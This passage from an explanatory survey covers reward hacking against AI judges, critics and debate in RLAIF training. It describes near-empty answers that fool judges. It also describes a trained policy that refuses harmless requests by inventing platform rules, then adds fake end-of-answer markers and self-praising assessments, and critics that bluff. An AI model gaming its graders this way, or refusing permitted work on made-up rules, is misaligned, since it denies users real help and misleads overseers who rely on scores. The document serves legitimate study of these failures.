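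Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" in four languages and a promise to solve the problem step by step. None of these answers the question, so a judge that accepts one is wrong. The next table gives each judge's false acceptance rate and its accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-checked test of how well judges compare answers with a reference.

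| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The first column varies by about three points and the second by about eighty. Someone choosing a judge by benchmark accuracy would have had no reason to reject Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the run that collapsed.

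The prompt for the general-purpose judges allowed only a yes or no. OpenAI's o1, which reasons internally before it replies, had the lowest average rate of false acceptance among them, which is consistent with the idea that reasoning helps. Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly, with mixed results. They asked four judges to reason step by step before deciding, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The average rate of false acceptance fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. On grade-school word problems, the 7B model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 82.0% to about 8% on competition mathematics but barely fell on the word problems. The test changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it can't separate their effects, but it does show that a judge asked to reason first can become easier to fool.

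Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, rather than the policy's, with the reference. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on the word problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions. If they are right, this might also explain why step-by-step reasoning sometimes makes judging worse, since it gives the judge more room to work out a solution and then credit the policy with it.

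### Retraining the judge

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as wrong. Such sentences usually describe an approach without carrying out any of it. They then fine-tuned a 7B model on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary graded answers. The resulting judge almost never accepted the ten near-empty answers, even though none of the ten were among the fragments, and its agreement with human graders stayed as high as GPT-4o's.

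Most of that improvement came from the ordinary data. A model fine-tuned on the 160,000 graded answers alone accepted 1.1% of the near-empty answers on average, down from 12.6% before fine-tuning. The extra fragments helped mainly in the worst case, where they cut the acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The retrained judge also replies yes or no without writing anything first, so its robustness does not come from writing critiques.

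These tests used fixed answers that Zhao and colleagues had chosen. They show that retraining fixed one known weakness, including on examples very similar to those in training. A policy trained against the new judge might find a different weakness. There are probably many, since searching a large collection of text for sentences similar to the known openers turned up new ones that fooled GPT-4o, one of them on half of the word problems.

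### Training a policy against a judge that reasons

The March 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues come closest to settling whether a judge that reasons can resist reward hacking during training. Their judges had far more preparation than those in the collapsed run, and the judging prompt included an explicit instruction to look for and mark down answers crafted to win a high score.

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, first scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then used these scores to train two kinds of judge from Qwen3 models:

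- Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, learned to output the gold judge's score directly.
- Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, which is called distillation. A round of reinforcement learning followed, with reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ the gold judge's. A score three points off still earns 0.89, and an unreadable one earns −1. This round mostly taught the judges to finish their output in the right format.

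Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on a broad mix of user requests. At intervals, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 requests held out from training. With reasoning judges, grading took as many GPUs as training, and a full run lasted about 120 hours.

Liu and colleagues first measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, reported on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reasoning gave the original Qwen3 models a clear advantage, except at the smallest size. After fine-tuning, the difference was small. The 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, between the 4B reasoning judge at 85.9 and the 8B reasoning judge at 89.3.

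The two kinds of judge produced different results in training. Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from the gold judge rose for a time and then collapsed. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but they still collapsed even with the 14B judge. A KL penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths tested, although it preserved part of the policy's accuracy in the school-mathematics experiment of Ackermann and colleagues.

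Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges again came close to the maximum reward, but this time their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, hacked less severely than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart. Their gold scores also peaked higher, but still declined afterward.

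### High scores for refusing

Going by the gold scores alone, the reasoning judges had worked. Liu and colleagues then read the answers of the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge.

The policy refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay about personal habits, and claimed that platform rules forbade them. It then wrote a false end-of-answer marker, followed by text that looked like someone else's assessment and praised the refusal as correct. After that, it invented a usage policy that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues found this pattern throughout more than 100 answers they inspected by hand. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to target the pattern, but the judge still gave the answers high marks.

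The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Here the judge was GPT-4.1, and the baseline for creative writing was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts it scored 39.1%, which is good for a model of its size but far below o3's 86.8%. Both judges it fooled come from OpenAI, so the result is weaker evidence about judges from other developers. The two Qwen policies scored lower, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

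This kind of reward hacking is more troublesome than the collapse under non-reasoning judges, which was revealed by a gap between the training judge's scores and the gold judge's. In this case, both judges' scores rose, as did the score on a respected public benchmark, while the answers became useless. Anyone who relied on a stronger model to check the weaker one would have concluded that training was going well. The sharp acceleration late in the run was a warning sign, but it was necessary to read the answers to know what it meant.

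### Which part of the reasoning mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the policies trained against reasoning judges scored so well with the gold judge. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training and how the policies' gold scores changed during training.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
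| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising to a high level |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Show hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Show hacking |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Show more severe hacking |
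| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high |

The rubrics were lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each request. With them, the 14B non-reasoning judge had the highest agreement with the gold judge in the table, but it did not prevent reward hacking during training. The distilled 4B judge and the 8B judge without distillation agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, but policies trained against them ended up with very different gold scores. Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore predicted training results poorly, even among reasoning judges.

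Effort here means the length of the judge's reasoning. The low-effort judge wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. When the judge reasoned at greater length, the policy approached the maximum reward more slowly and reached higher gold scores.

Distillation seems to be decisive. Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning on the gold judge's scores led to the same hacking as non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues infer that supervising the judge's reasoning, and not just its final score, may be essential. A less encouraging reading is that a judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge has probably picked up some of its weaknesses too, so text that fools one is likely to fool the other. Without distillation, the policy finds tricks that work only on its own judge, and the gold judge marks them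 down. On this reading, policies trained with distilled judges still hacked, but in ways the gold judge couldn't detect. The experiment can't show how much the policies really improved, because every score comes from a language model.

Judging answers in pairs didn't help either. In a further experiment, an 8B judge compared each answer with every other answer in its group, and the answer's reward was the share of those comparisons it won. This made training take about six times as long. The fine-tuned reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the non-reasoning one on 90.0%. Training against the non-reasoning judge again led to severe hacking. The Llama policy trained against the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to o3's scores on both.

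That policy, too, had learned to manipulate the comparison. It added false end-of-text markers, repeatedly praised its own answer, and restated the user's request with extra requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark the competing answer down for missing them. Arena-Hard normally corrects for style, such as length and formatting. Without this correction, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, the highest of any model compared.

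### A critique built on a false premise

In one example that Liu and colleagues print in full, the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, restated the user's request, repeated the invented rule as though it were real, and inferred that a refusal was correct. It then checked the answer for adversarial content, found none, and gave it a 9. Each step followed from the one before, but the judge had accepted a claim about the rules from the text it was supposed to be judging. Further reasoning from that claim only made the verdict look better supported.

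Writing a critique first therefore protects a judge best against faults that it can recognise but would overlook in a single pass, such as a wrong step in a calculation or an answer to a slightly different question. Catching such faults accounts for much of what the static tests measure, and it probably also explains why crude tricks take longer to succeed against a judge that reasons at length. A critique protects much less when the judge takes its premises from the answer it is evaluating, because the model that writes the critique has already been misled.

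Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on adversarial answers, updating their prompts as new tricks appear, and combining several judges. Training on adversarial answers resembles the retraining that worked for near-empty answers, but someone must first notice the trick, and in this case the scores gave them little reason to look. A second model given the same answer might also accept the invented rule. But if it were rewarded for getting the answer rejected, training would at least encourage it to point out that the user had asked for a harmless essay and hadn't received one.

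## How well separate critics catch confident wrong answers

A confident wrong answer is false but sounds sure and is well organized, so its style gives a reader no reason to doubt it. The refusals that cited invented usage rules are an extreme example. Models also write many such answers without being trained against a judge, so researchers can test how well a critic detects them before a policy adapts. A critic that does badly on this easier test is unlikely to do better on answers shaped by training.

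A critic's catch rate is the share of wrong answers in which it finds a real fault, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct answers to which it objects. Even if both rates stay fixed, an objection is less likely to be justified when fewer answers are wrong. A critic that catches 80% of wrong answers and objects to 10% of correct ones will raise 40 justified objections and 5 unjustified ones if 50 of 100 answers are wrong. If only 10 are wrong, it will raise 8 justified objections and 9 unjustified ones, so a judge that believes every objection will reject more correct answers than wrong ones on the critic's advice.

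### Critics for human readers

The first large experiments gave the critiques to people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to summarise passages and criticise summaries by imitating human-written examples. Labellers then looked for faults in summaries, with or without eight of the model's critiques. People had deliberately written some of the summaries to contain a fault that was hard to spot. Labellers found this fault 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them.

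The help didn't seem to make labellers more credulous. The people who had planted the faults considered 71% of the assisted labellers' objections valid, against 73% for labellers without help. But labellers with help still missed more than half of the planted faults. Labellers were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so a critic had more to add than it would with a judge that reads everything.

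Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can detect flaws in an answer that it can't describe. They had the model write two answers to the same question, then compared two ways of choosing between them. The first method kept the answer that the model estimated was less likely to contain a flaw. For the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people rated how serious each critique was, and the answer with the less serious critique was kept. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques leave out.

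On summaries, the model's estimates did better than its critiques, and the gap stayed about the same size across models of increasing capability. Results were mixed on tasks with a definite right answer. The estimates did better when the task was to find values that satisfy a logical formula, while the critiques did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Some of the gap on summaries may have little to do with faults that the model knew about but didn't state. For example, the model might have recognised a careless labeller's writing style and marked the summary down without identifying any fault. To the extent that the gap does reflect unstated knowledge, it limits how much any critic can help a judge, because the judge can check only the faults that the critic puts into words.

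In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4. Ordinary answers contain few clear faults to learn from, so contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They could consult an existing critic and were told to plant bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well with that reward model. Critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code were much worse.

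CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

The two tendencies went together. At answer time, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

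$$R + \lambda n$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for the critique, $n$ is the number of passages in the code that it quotes and comments on, and $\lambda$ is a setting they could adjust. A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which found more of the real bugs and also contained more spurious ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's output caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, so a reader who checks each objection can improve the trade-off. Nobody knew which balance would produce the best policy, because finding out would have taken a separate training run for each setting.

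CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw flawless-rated answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, and its critiques may also have swayed the people who read them, so the comparison can't separate these two effects. About three-quarters of CriticGPT's objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

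In both experiments, a person decided what to do with the critique, but in RLAIF a language model has to decide, and that model is often weaker than the critic.

### Five pairings with a free critic

The most detailed test of this arrangement is the May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, in which the critic could agree with the answer or object to it. In each of the five pairings, one model was both answerer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge. The study used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determined whether a program was correct, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where an answer had to match the target grid exactly.

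Their published counts give the following rates for the critics:

| Critic | Judge | Task | Objected to wrong answers | Objected to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 78% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programs | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 63% | 16% |

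The best of these critics approved more than a fifth of the wrong answers, and two of them approved about half. These rates make the critics look slightly better than they were, since an objection to a wrong answer counts as a catch even if the critic gave a bad reason. False alarms were rare except in the weakest pairing, where about a third of all objections were to correct answers.

The main comparison was between debate and the answerer's unopposed defence. The measure, macro-F1, averages the following score for correct answers and for wrong ones:

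$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false acceptances} + \text{false rejections}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for accepting correct answers and one for rejecting wrong answers, so wrong answers count for half of the result even when they are a small minority. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points in the Gemini pairing, 15.7 in the Opus pairing and 14.0 in the larger Qwen pairing. The last gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that as the safer estimate. The changes in the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairings, +1.4 and −0.2 points, were within noise.

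In the three pairings that improved, speeches after the critic's opening statement rarely changed the verdict. A judge that saw only the answer and that statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time with a judge that read the full debate. The next table therefore uses only the opening statement. Each cell gives false acceptances, then false rejections, as percentages of all answers.

| Answerer and critic | Judge reads the answer alone | Answer and the answerer's defence | Answer and one critique |
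|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 |

False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points between the answerer's defence and the full debate. This drop is also measured as a share of all answers, so it understates the effect on wrong ones. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 61% of these after the answerer's defence and 33% after the full debate. That is a large improvement, but a policy trained on those verdicts would still be rewarded for one wrong program in three.

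However, an RLAIF judge usually reads the answer with no added defence, so the first column is the more relevant baseline. Against it, only the larger Qwen pairing shows a big drop in false acceptances, from 17.0% to 7.9%. On the puzzles, the answerer's defence had persuaded judges to accept more wrong answers, and much of the critic's apparent benefit came from avoiding that. The Opus judge accepted slightly more wrong answers when it also read a critique than when it read the answer alone, though the difference is only about four puzzles.

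The critics helped the two puzzle judges mainly by keeping them from rejecting correct answers. Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself, and when it judged alone it rejected many correct solutions. A critic that had checked the solution and agreed with it nearly eliminated those false rejections. An opposing critic can't help in this way because it never agrees with a solution.

### What the judge has to do with the critique

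Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the unaided judge and the judge checks its claims. Their counts show that the larger Qwen critic met the first condition on programming, with a macro-F1 of about 0.86 compared with 0.66 for its judge alone. The gpt-oss critic did not meet it, scoring about 0.73 compared with 0.79 for its judge alone.

One programming problem illustrates the second condition. The task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that no such tree exists. The answerer's program tried to build a tree for any total of at least $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw only the answer, it checked the three sample inputs and one trivial case, ticked every item on a checklist and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out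 the true minimum. The judge rederived it and tested an input that neither debater had tried, three nodes with a total of 3. It worked out that even the flattest tree gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and rejected the program.

In another case, the gpt-oss-120b critic correctly flagged that a program would fail when its input was 0. It predicted that the program would print 0, but the program prints 4, and the right answer is 1. The gpt-oss-20b judge made a table of test cases and wrote that the code had a special rule for 0 and would print 1. The code has no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

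Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges checked by having Claude Opus label the judges' reasoning. No person reviewed a sample of those labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, though some of the differences between judges are large.

The two conditions hold or fail together in all five pairings, so the results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairings that improved were the most capable overall, and general capability could account for both conditions. For the pairings that didn't improve, the data can't rule out gains smaller than about three to five points.

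A follow-up experiment offers better evidence for the first condition because it changed only the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen model's answers and critiques and replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B. Macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge saw only the answer and stayed at 0.85 when it also saw a critique, so the benefit of the critique shrank from 18.5 points to 4.6. The hypothesis predicts that a better judge would benefit less, but the critique still helped even when all three roles used the same model.

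The measured gain from adding a critic also depends on how well the judge that works without one is prompted. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the answerer and build its own test cases, which led some judges to invent bugs. One rejected a correct program because of a fault that the preceding line of code ruled out, even though the answerer and the critic both said the program was right. Removing these instructions improved the smaller Qwen judge's verdicts on answers alone by 8.5 points, which cut the critic's advantage to 10.1 points. The same change made gpt-oss-20b worse, partly because it began to produce verdicts in an unreadable format.

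In June 2026, the team added competition mathematics with the same Qwen and gpt-oss pairings and reported that debate now helped in five of eight cases. The new results look weaker against a judge that reads only the answer:

| Mathematics pairing | Answer alone | Answer and the answerer's defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
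| gpt-oss-120b / 20b | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

All three judges had lower macro-F1 scores after reading the answerer's defence than after reading the answer alone. The gpt-oss pairing counts as a success because its judge scored higher with debate than with the defence, but neither form of criticism beat reading the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen pairing improved on both the defence and the answer alone.

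The update also reported that, in the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 on problems where the critic was right and 0.47 on problems where it was wrong. Hard problems may mislead the critic and judge independently, which would explain some of the difference. But the team concluded that the judges were probably endorsing the critic's view in many cases, despite instructions to verify it. Since the May labels showed high rates of checking, this suggests that a judge can write what looks like an independent check and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

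### When the tests are wrong

All these error rates assume that the ground truth is correct. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the same researchers found that debate raised the judge's false acceptance rate to 90%, compared with 30% for a judge that saw only the answer. They traced the increase to faults in the benchmark, and an automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

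In one task, the description asked for a series of dates that included both the start and the end of a range. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge accepted their solutions, which the benchmark counted as mistakes. A critic that looks for any way an answer might fail will find such discrepancies, and Elasky and colleagues argue that this makes debate more sensitive to bad tests than one-sided judging. They chose CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2 partly because their checks are more trustworthy.

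### Why critics miss faults

When critics approved a wrong answer in the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, they had adopted the answerer's framing in 85% to 100% of cases. They accepted the answerer's rule or its reading of the problem and confirmed that the rest followed. The gold judge had similarly reasoned carefully from an invented usage policy.

In one example, a critic accepted a wrong answer to a competition problem about giving candies to 25 students. The answerer interpreted one phrase as allowing any division of the students into groups, derived a total of 300 and presented it as the final answer. The critic called the derivation "logically sound" and said it had verified the arithmetic. The arithmetic was correct, but the official answer is not 300. To catch the error, the critic would have had to reread the problem and question the answerer's interpretation.

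False alarms on programming problems often came from critics tracing correct code incorrectly. One critic skipped the line that updated a counter, concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3, and repeated the trace after the answerer pointed out the skipped line. A judge that can't run the program may find such a trace convincing. Critics invented objections less often on the puzzles, where a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples that anyone can see.

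A critic is also likely to adopt a mistaken framing if it would have made the same mistake itself. In all five pairings, the answerer and the critic were the same model and the judge came from the same family, so the results can't show how many of the misses were due to shared mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offer a way to measure how far two models share their mistakes. They build on an older statistic called error consistency:

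$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate. With independent errors, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84, $k$ is 0.5 and both models are wrong on 12% of questions. A critic that solved each question itself would be wrong on 60% of the questions the answerer gets wrong, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option.

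Goel and colleagues compared the errors of 9 judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions, giving the judges no reference answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Accurate models also tend to resemble accurate judges, but similarity and marks were still correlated after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge.

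This experiment tested judges, so applying its result to critics is an inference. A critic also has to decide whether an answer is right, and it seems likely to overlook errors it would make itself. Using a critic from another model family is the obvious precaution, but it may help less over time. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even across developers, so two advanced models from competing companies may approve the same wrong answer.

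### Does an assured tone matter?

None of these experiments varied how confident an answer sounded while keeping its content fixed. McAleese and colleagues came closest, but they did the reverse by planting bugs in the answers and leaving the presentation largely intact. CriticGPT could often find an error in code that otherwise looked finished, but the experiment didn't test whether it would have found more if the answer had expressed doubt.

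The study by Elasky and colleagues, in which the answerer defends its answer, is another indirect test of whether confidence persuades judges. On the puzzles, the defence increased false acceptances (from 16.0% to 27.7% of all answers with the Opus judge), which is consistent with confidence being persuasive. But a defence also includes an explanation, which may account for some of the increase, and the same explanations helped judges recognise correct answers. Su tried to hold content fixed when rewriting answers, but varied their formatting rather than their confidence, and tested a judge rather than a critic.

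The cases where critics adopted an answer's framing give some reason to think that tone affects a critic less than structure does. Even an answer that states its reading of the problem tentatively can lead the critic to check everything except that reading. To test this directly, researchers could write hedged and confident versions of the same wrong and correct answers, keeping the claims and steps identical, and compare how often the critic catches errors and how often it objects to correct answers. Both rates are needed because a critic that distrusted confident answers would catch more errors but also object to more correct answers.

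## Training a policy against an opposing critic

The experiments on separate critics described so far used fixed answers, so no policy could adapt. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which an answerer and an opposing critic learn during the same run. They also trained the same starting model against the judge alone, so the experiment directly tests whether a critic reduces reward hacking.

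### From problem to reward

The tasks are competition mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each problem has a reference answer, so a program can check accuracy, but only one comparison run uses that check as its reward. Half of the problems are for training and half are for validation.

The policy is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy starts slightly below that level and overtakes the judge after a little training. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing to imitate a future in which developers use an older model to supervise the training of a stronger successor.

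In a debate with one critique, the answerer receives $r$, the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic receives $1-r$. In both roles, the policy reasons in a hidden section before it writes anything visible. Each run limits critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduces the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. A player that does not produce a valid reasoning section receives −1 instead of its share.

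A critic can write in a hidden section that a solution is right and still argue against it, because neither the judge nor the opponent sees that section.

The judge rules only on the final answer. A solution can contain a bad step and still end in the right number, so a critic that exposes the step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to work out the correct answer itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's intended advantage, which is that checking one named fault is easier than judging a whole answer.

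They compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the judge reads | Answerer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Problem and solution | Share of the judge's votes |
| Critique | Problem, solution and critique | Share of the judge's votes |
| Critique and rebuttal | The same, plus the answerer's reply to the critique | Share of the judge's votes, for both the solution and the reply |
| Ground truth | No judge | 1 if the final answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |

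### Training at a random turn

One policy writes every turn of a debate, and the votes come only at the end, so the final reward doesn't show which turn deserves the credit. The training procedure therefore picks one turn at random for each problem. The policy writes any earlier turns once, then writes several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each version to its own verdict. Training updates the weights only on the text of the chosen turn.

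If the procedure picks the critique, for example, the policy writes one solution and several critiques of it. The critiques that reduce the solution's votes the most become more probable. If it picks the solution, the policy writes several solutions, each followed by a single new critique. A weak solution can score well because it happened to get a weak critique, which adds noise to the answerer's reward.

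About half of each batch trains the answerer when there is one critique, but only about a third trains the opening solution when there is also a rebuttal. All updates change the same weights, so training in one role can interfere with the other. It might also help, since a policy that learns to find mistakes may make fewer of its own, but the experiment doesn't test this. The learning algorithm is proprietary, so the GRPO formulas in earlier sections describe these runs only approximately.

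Kenton and colleagues would keep only the answerer's first solution after training, so they judge the method mainly by how good that solution becomes. The critic and any rebuttal are there to improve the reward.

### Accuracy and verdicts during training

With the judge alone, the answerer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on the validation problems peaked early and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily as the answerer learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

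With an opposing critic, the reward rose less and MCC stayed level for much longer. Accuracy took longer to reach its peak, about 40% of the way through training, but then stayed close to it. The peaks were as follows:

| Reward | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge with opposing critic | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| Ground truth | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

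The paper's headline figure, 45% of the performance gap recovered, comes from these peaks:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

The numerator is the gain from adding the critic, and the denominator is the gain that a perfect check of the final answer would have given. The critic raised accuracy by about two percentage points. The judge alone had already taken the policy more than half the way from its starting accuracy to the ground-truth peak, so there wasn't much left to recover.

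That two-point difference also understates the critic's advantage, because it compares peak accuracies. Kenton and colleagues needed the answer key to find each peak. Without one, a developer who trained against the judge alone could not tell from the reward that accuracy had begun to fall. With the critic, stopping anywhere in the second half of the run gives roughly the peak accuracy. In practice, the difference between the two methods is therefore usually larger than two points, and it grows as training continues.

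Stable MCC matters too, because training pushes the policy less strongly towards correct answers as MCC falls. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the steadier verdicts also raised peak accuracy by giving the policy longer to learn mathematics before it mainly learned to persuade. They don't know why accuracy then levels off below the ground-truth result.

Accuracy could stay level even while the answerer and critic keep changing tactics in response to each other. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues paired answerers with critics saved 5% of the run earlier or later. The answerer won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic improved against a fixed answerer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the cycling Irving and colleagues feared, in which players repeatedly lose and relearn honest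 play.

Learning to persuade the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. In the ground-truth run, reward was far higher on training problems than on validation problems. The gap was much smaller with a judge, whether or not there was a critic. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap widened a lot for ground truth but only a little for the judge alone. They attribute this to the judge's weaknesses being similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn a trick on a few prompts and apply it widely.

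### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

If a critic helps by doing work the judge can't do, a weaker judge should need more help. Kenton and colleagues tested this by turning off the judge's hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself.

Without a critic, the answerer learned to fool the weakened judge faster than the standard one. One critique slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. Validation accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. With both, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the standard judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

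The weakened judge with a rebuttal started at a lower MCC than the standard judge with a critique, but the two declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting value. A judge with a low but steady MCC still favours correct answers, though the policy learns more slowly. If MCC starts high but falls quickly, the policy soon earns more reward by persuading the judge than by getting the mathematics right.

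This result is encouraging about the structure of debate but less encouraging about the arguments, because the critic often bluffed and the answerer's rebuttals became more forceful as well as more useful.

### Players told to mislead

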